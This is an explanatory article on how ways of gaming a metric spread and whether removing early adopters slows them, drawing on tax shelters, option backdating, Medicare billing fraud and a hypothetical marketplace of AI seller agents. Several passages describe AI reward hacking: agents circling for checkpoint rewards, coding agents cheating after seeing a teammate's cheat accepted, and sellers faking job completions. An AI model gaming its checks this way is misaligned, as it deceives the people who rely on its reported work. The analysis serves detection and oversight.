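# How Ways of Gaming a Metric Spread, and Whether Containing Early Discoverers Slows Them

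## What a metric exploit is and how it spreads

A metric exploit is a way of raising a score without serving the score's purpose. Taxpayers, medical practices, software projects and AI systems all use exploits, and an exploit that works for one user usually spreads to others. They discover it independently, copy it, buy it, or unknowingly install it with software. Anyone who runs a metric and learns that an exploit is in use has to judge how fast it will spread and whether removing the first few users would slow it down. Both judgements depend on how the exploit spreads.

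### Metrics, goals and exploits

A metric is a score that someone uses to reward, rank or select, as a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure. For example, a school system whose goal is to educate children looks at test results. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) presents such proxies as unavoidable, since any competition to promote an abstract goal has to rank the competitors by some proxy for it.

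Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, express the relationship between a goal and a metric in symbols. For each possible state s of a system, G(s) is its value for the goal and M(s) is its score on the metric. The person who runs the metric, whom they call the regulator, has too little information to act on G, so they pick a threshold c and accept the states for which M(s) ≥ c, hoping that a high M comes with a high G.

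An exploit is a method that raises M without raising G, whether or not it breaks a rule. When an AI system uses one against the automated check that scores its work, researchers call it reward hacking. In a well-known early case, an agent learned to circle endlessly in the racing game CoastRunners, collecting checkpoint rewards and never finishing the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats this case as the standard illustration.

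People can game a metric that nobody has declared official. Programmers treat a GitHub project's star count as a sign of its popularity. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) examined 18,617 projects with suspected fake-star campaigns and about 301,000 accounts linked to those campaigns.

### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the popular wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. A University of Cambridge page credits Marilyn Strathern, following Hoskin, with the shorter, more general restatement. It also repeats an encyclopaedia's explanation that the original law held in finance because financial institutions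 can easily devise new types of assets.

A metric can also mislead when nobody reacts to being measured, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the ways this can happen. If the score equals the goal plus random noise, the highest scorers are partly lucky. A relationship between the score and the goal that held for ordinary scores may not hold for extreme ones. The regulator's own action can also break that relationship. For example, someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may build so many that the windmills change the wind.

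In the adversarial form of the law, agents with their own goals influence the metric because they know someone relies on it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this form to Campbell's law, which holds that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Their best-known example is the cobra effect. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

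In the formal version of the cobra story, the reward adds the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal. The agent then looks for another cause of the score, Y, that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric, and increases it. In the cobra story, Y was breeding snakes. This suggests why a metric can pass every test on historical data and still fail in use. Nobody had a reason to vary Y before the reward existed, so the old data contain no record of what happens when someone does.

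### A marketplace of 1,000 AI sellers

Suppose an online marketplace hosts 1,000 AI agents that sell services such as translating documents or fixing bugs. To steer buyers towards agents that do the work, the operator ranks them by a completion score, based on the jobs each agent's record shows as finished, and shows buyers only the top 100. Then one agent finds a way to record completions without doing the work. It climbs into the top 100 and displaces an honest seller, which buyers no longer see.

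Markets of this general kind exist, though the payments are tiny. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, studied 66 million payments involving AI agents over 157 days, which totalled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. They warn that simple rankings by sales volume are open to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Chishti (2026), in *AgentReputation*, says existing reputation systems fail in AI marketplaces partly because agents can optimise against whatever procedure evaluates them.

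The closest real counterpart to the example is ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents and publishing ratings of them, including their success rate. It launched in January 2026 and drew more than 170,000 registrations across three blockchains by mid-May. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fake identities. With those reviewers' ratings removed, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no valid rating left.

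### When a metric fails

One dishonest seller in the top 100 does buyers little harm. Metric failure occurs when selecting by the metric no longer favours those who serve the goal. In the marketplace, the completion score has failed when a buyer who picks from the top 100 is no more likely to get the work done than one who picks at random from all 1,000 sellers.

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the effect of selecting for a high score depends on how the gap between score and goal is distributed. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. But if the gaps are occasionally enormous (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so choosing a higher scorer from that group tends to mean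 choosing a worse one. An exploit that lets a seller add unlimited completions could plausibly produce gaps that large.

Users can cause the failure together even if none of them could cause it alone. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a simple model in which the metric tracks the goal up to some limit a and runs against it beyond that limit. Each agent can push the metric by less than a, but their pushes add up to more than a. Spread therefore matters more to the operator than the first discovery does, and an operator who assesses the harm from each seller separately would find nothing alarming.

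### Four routes to a second user

A second seller can also discover the exploit independently, without having seen anyone else use it. For example, a call-centre worker whose bonus depends on short calls might notice that hanging up early brings the average down. AI agents may be especially prone to independent discovery. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar underlying models and so to share failure modes. Two sellers running on the same model could plausibly find the same exploit in the same week without any contact.

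Copying means taking up an exploit after seeing or hearing about someone else using it. For example, the worker at the next desk asks how her colleague's average got so low, and starts hanging up too. Copiers don't have to invent the exploit themselves, and this can make cheating much more common. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of AI coding agents cheated in a first round, when they had nobody to copy, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

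The exploit may also come from a promoter, who sells many clients the exploit or the service of carrying it out. A taxpayer can buy a tax shelter from an accounting firm without having discovered it or knowing another customer. According to CBS News, a US Senate subcommittee spent a year examining four shelters that the accounting firm KPMG had sold, and concluded that the people who devise and sell modern shelters drive them more than unscrupulous taxpayers do. Senator Carl Levin called the professional groups behind them "the real engine".

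Last, the exploit can arrive through shared tooling, meaning the code, prompts, memory, message channels, training data or models that many agents use. A clinic that installs a flawed records program can end up reporting something false without anyone there intending it. The US government's case against eClinicalWorks, a vendor of health-records software, shows how this could happen. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR vendor, executives to pay $155M for allegedly misrepresenting software's capabilities* explains that the health department offered incentive payments to providers who showed meaningful use of certified software. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the government contended the vendor had hidden from the certifier that its program fell short of the requirements. If so, every customer who claimed a payment based on that certificate scored better than the software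 deserved. The vendor and some of its employees paid $155 million to settle. A shared tool can also have promoters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* reports that the settlement also covered an allegation that the company had paid kickbacks to certain customers. According to the hospital association's report, the alleged purpose was to have them promote the product.

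With AI agents, the tool may be the agent itself. Hammond and colleagues point out that people can duplicate software agents quickly and cheaply, and that developers and users keep or discard them based on performance. A company that runs several sellers in the marketplace might clone whichever one ranks highest. If that seller ranks highest because of the exploit, its clones will have the exploit too, though nobody at the company chose to copy it.

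### Why the route matters

Containment means removing, silencing or isolating known users of an exploit so that others don't learn it. Its natural target is an early discoverer, one of the first users, who found the exploit without copying it from someone else. The operator's benefit from removing one depends on the route by which the exploit spreads.

| Route | What the second seller needs | Effect of removing the early discoverer |
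|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The same opening, and enough attempts to find it | None; the opening is still there |
| Copying | Sight or news of someone else's use | Fewer sellers learn of it, if the removal comes early enough |
| Promoter | Money and a contact | None, unless the discoverer is also the promoter |
| Shared tool | An installation or an update | None, unless the discoverer also supplies the tool |

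If a promoter is spreading an exploit to a list of clients, banning the first seller takes away at most one of those clients. If the exploit is in a code library that every seller installs, the library will keep delivering it to new sellers after the ban. But both routes are vulnerable because many users depend on one source. Fixing the library reaches even sellers the operator has never identified. If fifty sellers each found the exploit alone, the operator has no common supplier to act on.

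It is therefore hard to tell where to act from a count of users alone. On BNB Smart Chain, Xiong and colleagues found that just 76 reviewers had written all 29,444 ratings of 4,310 agents. Even if the suspect accounts were banned, their owners could return almost for free, because the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was under six cents on every chain studied.

Different users can pick up the same exploit by different routes. For example, one seller finds the exploit, a promoter packages it for clients, and the clients' rivals watch and copy them. The mix of routes can change as the exploit spreads. Growth models reduce this mix to two rates. The copying rate covers uptake that rises with the share of peers already using the exploit, and the discovery rate covers all other uptake, including through promoters and tools.

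### Legal avoidance, rule-breaking and fraud

Some exploits are legal and others are not, and the evidence on how they spread covers both. Legal avoidance follows the rules as written but defeats their purpose. Manheim cites the energy company Enron, which legally timed maintenance to shift electricity prices in its favour. Rule-breaking violates a condition set by the metric's operator, such as a marketplace's terms of service or a task's instructions, and may or may not be illegal. The agents in Vaid's experiments broke an explicit instruction. Fraud is unlawful deception for gain. The eClinicalWorks case involved allegations of fraud, which the company paid to settle.

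In the marketplace, a seller that splits one job into ten trivial ones and finishes them all is practicing avoidance, as long as the terms allow it. A seller that marks unfinished jobs as complete is breaking the terms. If it then keeps buyers' money for work it never did, its owner may be committing fraud. If the operator later forbids splitting jobs, doing so changes from avoidance to a violation.

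Whether an exploit is legal affects how fast it spreads and how much of that spread an investigator can see. A promoter can advertise a lawful scheme openly, and its users have less reason to hide. People who commit fraud conceal it, so the known cases are only those that were caught. Fear of fines or prosecution may also keep people and firms from copying an exploit, but it would not hold back AI agents in an experiment, which face neither. A rate of spread estimated from openly marketed tax shelters could therefore be too high for billing fraud, while one based on prosecuted frauds would probably leave out many users.

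## Checking whether users copy an exploit or find it alone

Removing an early discoverer can slow an exploit only if other users would have learned it from them, so an operator needs to know how much of the uptake is copying. Connected users can take up an exploit at about the same time without copying each other, so similar timing doesn't prove that it spread between them. Better evidence comes from comparing users who saw the exploit with otherwise similar users who didn't.

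### Why linked users adopt together

Suppose the marketplace operator finds 40 sellers recording jobs they never did, and 30 of them belong to developers who post in the same online forum. The developers may have copied one another. Or they may have found the exploit separately, and share a forum because they all build cheap, high-volume sellers, which gain the most from false completions.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates it with two college students, Pat and Lee. Each had recently been injured, and their injuries led them to become friends and also changed their weight. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weight changes might conclude that one student had influenced the other's weight.

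Linked people also tend to share surroundings. The forum's members might all use the same job-tracking service, and an update to it might have made false completions easy to record. Members would then start recording them within days of each other, even if nobody mentioned the trick in the forum.

Even if sellers A and B influence each other's use of the exploit, the direction may be unclear: A may have influenced B, B may have influenced A, or each may have encouraged the other. With data from only one point in time, the operator has one correlation from which to estimate two effects. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993, because it resembles trying to tell whether a person or their mirror image moves first. Comparing a user with their group's average doesn't help, since the user's own behaviour affects the group.

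Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that these difficulties are the normal case. Without strong assumptions, or data on all the traits that matter, an analyst can't separate homophily, social influence and the direct effect of a person's own traits. They also gave examples showing that a popular shortcut, checking whether the association is stronger in one direction along a tie than in the other, can't identify a causal effect.

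An operator can also mistake copying for independent discovery. Shalizi and Thomas showed that simple imitation can create a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even if the traits don't affect the choices. If most of the 40 sellers were translators, perhaps one found the exploit and others copied it, since translators mostly know other translators. The operator might wrongly decide that translation work is especially easy to fake.

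In principle, the operator could record every trait that affects both sellers' ties and their uptake of the exploit, and compare only sellers with the same traits. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects* considers this generally impossible for human social networks, because the data are expensive and the list of relevant traits is open-ended. It may be somewhat easier in a marketplace of AI agents, where the operator could require each seller to disclose its underlying model and tools, though the developers' motives would still be missing from the data.

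### What the shape of an adoption curve reveals

An operator who doesn't know the ties between users may still know how many had the exploit each month. If 10% of the remaining honest sellers discover it independently every month, then out of 1,000 sellers, 100 start in the first month, 90 in the second and 81 in the third, so uptake is fastest at the beginning. Uptake through copying starts slowly because there are few users to copy. If the copying rate is 0.5 a month, about 5 sellers start in a month when 10 already use the exploit, and about 125 when 500 do. Uptake then slows as fewer honest sellers remain.

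Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compared three kinds of copying. In contagion, people adopt after contact with an adopter. In a social-threshold process, they wait until enough others have adopted, and in social learning, they wait for enough evidence that adopting is worthwhile. Social learning might describe a cautious seller who waits until several rivals have risen in the ranking without being banned. Each process leaves what Young calls a footprint on the adoption curve, a restriction on how the curve can accelerate that holds under very few assumptions about how adopters differ.

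A footprint can count against a particular explanation. For example, if uptake of an exploit accelerates for months, the operator can reject the simple model in which every seller discovers it at a constant rate. But the operator can't conclude that sellers are copying, because the discovery rate may have risen. A promoter might have hired more salespeople, or a software update might have made the exploit easier to find. Young writes that this kind of analysis "is not an identification strategy" and can't replace good data on individuals.

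Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, found that two different accounts fit a typical adoption curve. People may learn from each other, or they may differ in circumstances such as wealth and adopt when they reach their own threshold. The usual pattern of spread across space also fits both accounts, so mapping adoption doesn't show which is correct.

A Norwegian tax shelter shows why accelerating uptake isn't enough to establish that users copied one another. In 2005, shareholders could defer future taxes by moving their shares into a new holding company before the end of the year. *Social Networks and Tax Avoidance* (Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle, 2018) used official registers to trace uptake. About 0.1% of shareholders had set up a shelter by 17 June, 1.0% by 1 November, 3.2% by 1 December and 8.2% by the deadline. The exploit could have spread from person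 to person at increasing speed, but thousands of people could also have independently left their paperwork until December.

### Four tests, from strongest to weakest

To tell copying from independent discovery, an operator needs data on individual users and what they were exposed to. The table lists four kinds of evidence, starting with the strongest.

| Test | What it needs | How it can mislead |
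|---|---|---|
| Random exposure | Control over who sees the exploit or its results | Exposed users may tell the others, which hides part of the effect |
| Eligibility cut-off | A rule that admits some users and excludes others who are nearly identical, plus data on their ties | The result may hold only near the cut-off, and something else may change there |
| Timing along known links | Dates of uptake, and ties that formed earlier | Similar users choose each other, and the same news may reach both |
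| Shared fingerprints | Records with enough arbitrary detail to make coincidence unlikely | Users of one supplier have the same marks as copiers |

Randomly exposing users to the exploit is the strongest test because the exposed and unexposed groups will have similar traits, incentives and surroundings, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite an experiment with random exposure by Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez, on social interactions in decisions about retirement plans.

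An operator can hardly teach a working exploit to randomly chosen customers, but the marketplace could randomly choose which sellers see their rivals' completion records. If those sellers take up the exploit more often, visibility must have caused the difference. Researchers can expose AI agents to an exploit directly, because nobody is harmed when a test agent cheats on a test task. Either experiment would measure how users respond to exposure, but the operator would still have to find out how often users are exposed in ordinary use.

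### An eligibility cut-off in Norway

The Norwegian shelter arose from a tax reform that took effect on 1 January 2006. From then on, individuals paid 28% tax on share income above a risk-free return, including dividends, which had previously been exempt. Companies that owned shares didn't pay this tax, so individuals could postpone it by holding their shares through a company. Moving existing shares into a company would normally have triggered a tax bill, but a transitional rule waived it during 2005. Norwegians set up 16,483 such holding companies that year. The shelter was legal and the government had written the rule that allowed it, so the case is better evidence about open avoidance than about concealed fraud.

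From June 2005, the rule required the new company to hold at least 10% of the firm whose shares it received. A person with 10.1% of a firm could set up a shelter alone, while a person with 9.9% had to buy more shares or join with another owner. Alstadsæter and colleagues used shareholdings from 2004, before anyone could have adjusted them to fit the rule. Roughly 10.5% of owners just below the cut-off set up a shelter, and the rate was about 4 percentage points higher among owners just above it.

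This shows only that people respond to their own eligibility. The researchers looked for copying by comparing the relatives of owners on either side of the line. Suppose two women have similar finances, but one has a brother who owns 10.1% of a firm and the other has a brother who owns 9.9%. The women may resemble their brothers, but that resemblance shouldn't change abruptly at 10%. If women with brothers just above the line set up more shelters of their own than women with brothers just below it, their brothers' eligibility is the likely cause.

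Firms often divide their shares into equal parts, and an owner with exactly one tenth may differ from an owner with 9.9% in ways that could distort the comparison, so the researchers removed holdings that were exact fractions. Relatives also often own identical stakes in the same family firm, so when one crosses the threshold the other does too. To avoid mistaking this for influence, the researchers kept only pairs of relatives who didn't own shares in the same firm.

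Having a relative above the line raised a person's own uptake by 2.8 percentage points (standard error 1.1) in the widest range, which covered relatives who held 5% to 15% of a firm. This estimate allows for a separate trend on each side of the line. Most of the other full-sample estimates were between 1 and 4 points. In the narrowest range, 9.5% to 10.5%, the effect disappeared after allowing for those trends. But that estimate rests on only 1,935 ties and has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is compatible with both no effect and an effect of 3 points. The evidence for influence between relatives is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

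The pattern of responses also supports it. Among owners who had received no dividends in 2004, crossing the line had no reliable effect on their own uptake, and most estimates of the effect on their relatives were small and statistically insignificant. Owners who had received dividends responded strongly, and so did their families. The relatives who responded most had received no dividends themselves. In one estimate, their uptake roughly doubled, rising by about 4 points. They had less to gain and had probably paid less attention to the reform. Alstadsæter and colleagues conclude that relatives probably passed on knowledge or made the shelter cheaper to set up.

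The comparison measures the effect of a relative's eligibility, which can differ from the effect of the relative's decision. An eligible brother might investigate the shelter, decide against it and still tell his sister about it. Or his accountant might call her after setting up his company, in which case his eligibility would have led her to adopt without her copying him. An operator who finds an effect like this still has to find out who passed on the exploit.

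An analysis of the same data without the cut-off showed that people with a relative who had set up a shelter before 17 June were 7.6 percentage points more likely to set one up eventually. Controlling for age, education and other demographic traits barely changed this gap, but also controlling for income, wealth and dividends reduced it to 5.5 points. At least some of the original association therefore came from relatives having similar finances. Other, unmeasured similarities may account for some of the rest.

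The timing of uptake gave clearer evidence. In the last eight weeks of the year, people were more likely to set up a shelter if a relative had done so the week before, and controlling for finances made little difference. Lasting similarities between relatives can't easily explain why they act a week apart, although a newspaper article might. In some estimates using the cut-off, having a relative just above it brought a person's uptake forward by as much as 20 days. Those estimates depend on an assumption about how adoption dates are distributed, and simpler ones were mostly too imprecise to show an effect.

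### Timing along ties between firms

Most operators won't have a convenient cut-off, but they may still know when each user started using the exploit and which users were already connected. If exploits spread through those connections, a user should be more likely to start after a connected user has. Plenty of data for this test exists on companies, because directors often sit on several boards and could carry an idea from one to another.

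Brown (2011), in *The Spread of Aggressive Corporate Tax Reporting*, studied how a tax shelter based on corporate-owned life insurance spread. A company takes out this insurance on people such as employees and directors, and receives the payout itself (Congressional Research Service, *Corporate-Owned Life Insurance (COLI)*, 2011). Some companies bought it mainly for the tax benefits. Brown found that firms were more likely to adopt the shelter when they shared directors with firms that used it. Brown also found weak evidence of geographic spread, and no evidence that adoption was concentrated among particular audit firms or industries.

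In an earlier doctoral dissertation on the same shelter, Brown (2008) concluded that the results didn't support imitation. Those tests covered how common the shelter was in a firm's industry and whether the firm shared an auditor with an earlier user. The later result suggests that Brown had looked for imitation along the wrong ties. Similarly, if an operator finds no spread between sellers in the same category, sellers with the same owner, developer or forum may still be copying each other.

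Brown identified the shelter's users from their published accounts, especially the notes that explain why a firm's tax differs from the standard rate. A firm that used the shelter without disclosing it would therefore count as a non-user. If directors also spread disclosure habits between boards, some of the apparent spread of the shelter could be a spread of disclosure instead.

Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, studied backdating, a more secretive practice. A company backdates a stock option by falsely recording an earlier grant date, usually one when the share price was low. This makes the option more valuable to the executive, while the grant looks ordinary in the records. Companies were more likely to start backdating if one of their directors also sat on the board of a company that had already done it. The increase was about a third of the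 overall probability of backdating, so if 9% of companies backdated, for example, it would be 3 percentage points.

Bizjak and colleagues thought it unlikely that each company had invented backdating independently, because companies didn't disclose it. Secrecy stops outsiders from copying a practice, but executives with the same incentives could still think of it themselves. Companies with more volatile share prices, which had more to gain from choosing the date, were also more likely to start backdating. The board ties are better evidence of copying than the secrecy.

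Besides shared directors, a shared auditor or location helped to explain which companies started backdating. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* reports that the odds were 53% to 88% higher for companies whose law firm had another backdating client, even after controlling for board ties and location. Brown's result on audit firms was different, which suggests that the important ties vary between exploits, so it would be risky for an operator to assume that the next exploit will spread through the same ones.

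*Network ties among low-tax firms* (Brown and Drake, 2014) studied tax avoidance in general and found that firms with more board ties to low-tax firms paid less cash tax relative to their income. The association was stronger when the two firms had similar operations and strategies, when the shared director was an executive, and when the firms used the same local auditor. The stronger association between similar firms fits copying, because a firm can more easily use a method from a firm like itself. But homophily would also produce it, since similar firms can arrive at similar tax plans independently.

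*Offshore Expertise for Onshore Companies* (Jiang, Kubick and colleagues, 2018) examines directors with connections to companies in the Bahamas, Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. The presence or arrival of such a director was associated with an effective tax rate 1 to 3 percentage points lower, and firms used more tax-haven subsidiaries after the director arrived. This order of events fits the idea that directors bring knowledge with them, but a board that had already decided to move profits offshore might recruit someone who knew how to do it.

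A better comparison is between firms that start in the same position but have different partners. Müller and Weinrich (2020), in *Tax Knowledge Diffusion via Strategic Alliances*, compared firms with relatively high taxes that allied with low-tax partners to similar firms that allied with high-tax partners. Tax rates fell by 4.3 percentage points more in the group with low-tax partners, and the decrease became significant about two years after the alliance began. Both groups started with high rates, so any natural drift back towards the average should have affected both. But the firms chose their partners, and a firm that wanted lower taxes might have looked for a partner that already had them.

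In *Tax Planning Diffusion, Real Effects, and Sharing of Benefits* (2018), Cen, Maydew and colleagues followed suppliers and their main customers over time, so permanent similarities between partners couldn't explain the results. Suppliers' tax rates fell after they began working with a low-tax customer. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with made-up partnerships.

A marketplace operator could apply that check by randomly reassigning the ties between sellers and rerunning the test. If false ties predict uptake as well as real ones do, the original result probably reflects a general trend. Sellers joined by a false tie should also be as similar to each other as real partners are in traits such as service type, price and underlying model. Otherwise, the check won't rule out homophily.

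### Shared fingerprints

The exploit itself sometimes shows where it came from. Two sellers' false records might contain the same unusual sentence, spelling mistake or unnecessary line of code. The more arbitrary the shared detail, the less likely it is that both sellers produced it independently, and several such matches are strong evidence of a common source. A shared method is little evidence of copying if it is the only sensible way to do something.

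A matching fingerprint doesn't identify the shared source. If two sellers have the same odd sentence in their records, one may have copied the other, or both may have bought the text from the same promoter or installed the same tool. Dates can help, but the earliest record the operator has found may not be the first. A match also doesn't show whether the copier would soon have discovered the exploit anyway, which the operator needs to know to judge what removing the source would achieve. For these reasons the test comes last, even though a good match can rule out coincidence almost completely.

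The method is less reliable for AI agents. Agents built on the same model may independently write nearly identical code, so the operator needs a baseline for how often matches occur without copying. One way to get it is to run several isolated copies of the model on the task and count how often the supposed fingerprint appears. A capable agent can also rewrite a copied exploit in different code, so finding no match is weak evidence against copying.

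### Home health billing in Miami and Los Angeles

Several of these problems can occur together, as in US home health care. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, pays agencies to provide nursing and therapy to patients who can't leave home. A physician has to approve the treatment. The metric is the amount of care an agency bills for, and the goal is for patients to receive care they need. An agency can raise its billing by charging for useless services or for visits that never took place.

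O'Malley, Bubolz and Skinner (2023), in *The diffusion of health care fraud*, examined spending in 306 regions. Medicare's home health spending more than doubled between 2002 and 2009, from $14.9 billion to $33.7 billion in constant dollars, but a few regions accounted for much of the growth. Spending per enrollee quadrupled in Miami, from $802 to $3,229, while the number of agencies there rose about tenfold. Spending per enrollee rose only from $782 to $861 in Los Angeles, and reached $1,175 in Fort Lauderdale, which borders Miami.

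All these agencies billed the same federal programme, so the basic incentive alone can't explain the difference between the two cities. O'Malley and colleagues proposed that fraudulent methods spread between agencies that treat the same patients. One agency might learn from another how to bill fraudulently, and that the other hadn't been caught. They assumed that each additional patient shared by the same two agencies adds less to this learning than the one before. A patient who connects many agencies would then spread a method further than several patients who all connect the same two.

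Their patient-sharing index uses this idea by counting a link for every pair of agencies that treated the same patient in a year. A patient treated by z agencies creates z(z − 1)/2 links, because each agency pairs with z − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. A patient shared by five agencies therefore creates 10 links, while five patients who each use two agencies create only five in total.

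For a whole region, the index is

L / (L + S)

where L is the total number of links and S is the number of patients who used only one agency. It ranges from 0, when no patient used more than one agency, to 1, when every patient did. O'Malley and colleagues give an example of two regions with 20 patients and ten agencies each. In one, nine patients use two agencies and eleven use one, so the index is 9 / (9 + 11) = 0.45. In the other, one patient uses all ten agencies and the remaining 19 use one each. That single patient creates 45 links, and the index is 45 / (45 + 19) = 0.70.

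In regions whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2002, spending per enrollee grew by about $180 more by 2009, or $85 more when the researchers adjusted for spending in 2002. High spending in 2002 didn't predict growth in the index, which makes it less likely that high billing led agencies to share more patients.

The association was weaker when O'Malley and colleagues compared each region with itself over time. The spending associated with one standard deviation of the index fell from $173 to $32. Most of the original association therefore came from lasting differences between regions. These could include the pattern of ties, but also local laws and the supply of people willing to commit fraud. Florida, for example, lets entrepreneurs who aren't clinicians own agencies.

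The researchers also looked at individual agencies, measuring each one's billing only on patients who used no other agency. Two agencies that share a patient both bill for that patient, so their totals could rise together without any learning. Agencies with many high-billing partners tended to bill slightly more the following year. Raising both the number of partners and their average billing from the mean to the 90th percentile predicted an increase of about 0.065 standard deviations. This estimate controls for the agency's own billing in the previous year, which may already reflect earlier learning, so the full effect could be larger.

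Some of the linked agencies may instead have had the same owner. O'Malley and colleagues note that criminal organisations have shared patient identities among agencies they own. Shared identities would then indicate common ownership, and the spread of billing from one agency to another would be one organisation expanding its business. Restricting the analysis to patients of a single agency doesn't rule this out, because a dishonest owner could inflate every patient's bills. The index's earlier date doesn't rule it out either, because a criminal group might set up its network in 2002 and increase its billing later.

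Whether agencies copied each other or shared an owner matters for enforcement, because closing one agency does little if its owner can move the patient identities to another. Ownership records could separate the two explanations. If common ownership explains the growth in billing, only links between agencies in the same ownership group should predict it, but if agencies copied each other, links between agencies with different owners should predict it too. The published analysis doesn't split the links this way, so it doesn't show how much of the growth in Miami came from copying.

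The index also can't fully explain where billing surged. In 2010 Los Angeles had the fifth-highest index in the country, at 0.37, although its spending had barely grown. Miami's index was 0.65. Shared patients may make it easier for fraud to spread, but a region can evidently have many of them without a surge in billing.

Finally, nobody observed the fraud directly. O'Malley and colleagues treated unusually high billing as a sign that fraud was more likely, and acknowledge that some of Miami's growth could have been legitimate. They controlled for mortality, and the index was unrelated to it, so sicker patients are less likely to explain the pattern. They also used a second indicator of fraud, which was whether the Justice Department had set up a special team to prosecute it in the area. Of the 15 regions with the highest billing in 2009 or 2010, 11 were in areas with these teams. But the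 department had opened its Miami office largely because billing was rising there, so the two indicators aren't independent. Medicare's administrators have access to confirmed cases, so they could run a better test by checking whether proven fraud spread along the same links.

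## Tracing the promoters who sell an exploit

When a promoter sells an exploit, people who have never met can take it up in the same month, without news of it having to travel between friends or company boards. The best-documented promoters sold tax shelters to wealthy Americans in the late 1990s. Others sell scientific publications, product reviews and recommendations from AI assistants.

### Why promoters standardise an exploit

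Suppose a programmer spends $90,000 working out how to create false completions that the marketplace's checks don't catch. Setting up the exploit for each seller costs another $100, and many sellers can afford and will pay $1,000 for it. The programmer earns $900 per sale after setup, which recovers the investment after 100 sales and leaves a profit of $180,000 after 300. If the programmer designed the exploit for only one seller, that seller would have to pay more than $90,000, which few could afford.

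These costs encourage a promoter to sell every client the same thing, because customizing it adds to the cost of each sale. They also make advertising worthwhile, since almost all the revenue from an extra sale is profit. The main obstacle to a sale is often the buyer's fear of being caught, so a promoter may sell protection along with the exploit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) reports that the accounting firm KPMG told salespeople for a tax shelter called SC2 to mention that buyers could get insurance against any back taxes and penalties for a small premium.

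Secrecy protects the investment. A rival who learns the design can sell it without spending the $90,000, and an operator who learns it can block it for every client at once. But a promoter reveals something to a new person with each sales pitch. KPMG made some potential buyers sign non-disclosure agreements, explained its products on whiteboards and collected any written material before the meeting ended. Yet its telemarketers called thousands of companies about SC2. In December 2001 an employee complained that the list of targets had reached 3,184 companies and would probably attract the attention of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. A senior official then ordered all marketing to stop, by which time only 58 companies had bought the shelter.

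A promoter's ideal number of clients also depends on the metric. One person's tax shelter doesn't make another's less valuable, except by raising the risk of exposure. But the marketplace shows buyers only 100 sellers, so a promoter with 300 clients can't get them all onto the list. The promoter might earn more by charging 50 clients a higher price, or by not telling clients how many others there are.

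### A model of price, legal risk and uptake

*Marketed tax avoidance* (Li, Gamannossi degl’Innocenti and Rablen, 2023) models schemes that promoters sell to many taxpayers as legal. Its main example is the United Kingdom, where promoters have moved beyond the very rich to contractors, agency workers and other people on middle incomes. In 2012 the National Audit Office estimated that the UK had 50 to 100 active promoters.

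In the model, a promoter pays a fixed cost to enter the market and a set-up cost for each client. Passing an extra pound through a client's scheme then costs nothing. The promoter charges either a minimum fee or a price p for each pound of tax avoided, whichever is greater. The minimum fee keeps out clients whose payments wouldn't cover the cost of setting them up. In one set of interviews, former users of British schemes said they had encountered minimum fees from £5,000 to £1 million.

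The tax authority challenges the scheme in court and wins with probability φ. If it wins, clients must pay the tax after all and can't recover the promoter's fee, but they don't pay a fine. A client who has income X after tax, avoids an amount A and pays a fee F has expected utility

φ log(X − F) + (1 − φ) log(X − F + A)

The first term covers defeat in court and the second covers success. The logarithm makes clients cautious, because losing a pound hurts them more than gaining a pound helps.

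The model predicts that taxpayers below a certain income buy nothing, since the minimum fee would outweigh the expected benefit. Everyone above that income avoids their entire tax bill, T. Promoters can achieve this by setting a price that satisfies

(1 − φ − p)X = p(1 − p)T

This is the highest price at which a client who pays more than the minimum fee still wants to avoid their whole tax bill. For example, if a client has a tax bill of £30,000 and £70,000 left after tax, and the authority has a 15% chance of winning, the promoter can charge about 78p per pound avoided. If the chance doubles to 30%, the price falls to about 60p, and the client still avoids the full £30,000.

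Greater legal risk therefore reduces the promoter's income much more than it reduces uptake. Only clients close to the minimum income drop out, and they have the least tax to avoid. If the authority becomes stronger still, some promoters stay out of the market, but the others take their clients. Avoidance collapses only when a promoter couldn't cover its costs even without competitors. Li and colleagues conclude that court challenges alone would restrict supply less than earlier models predicted.

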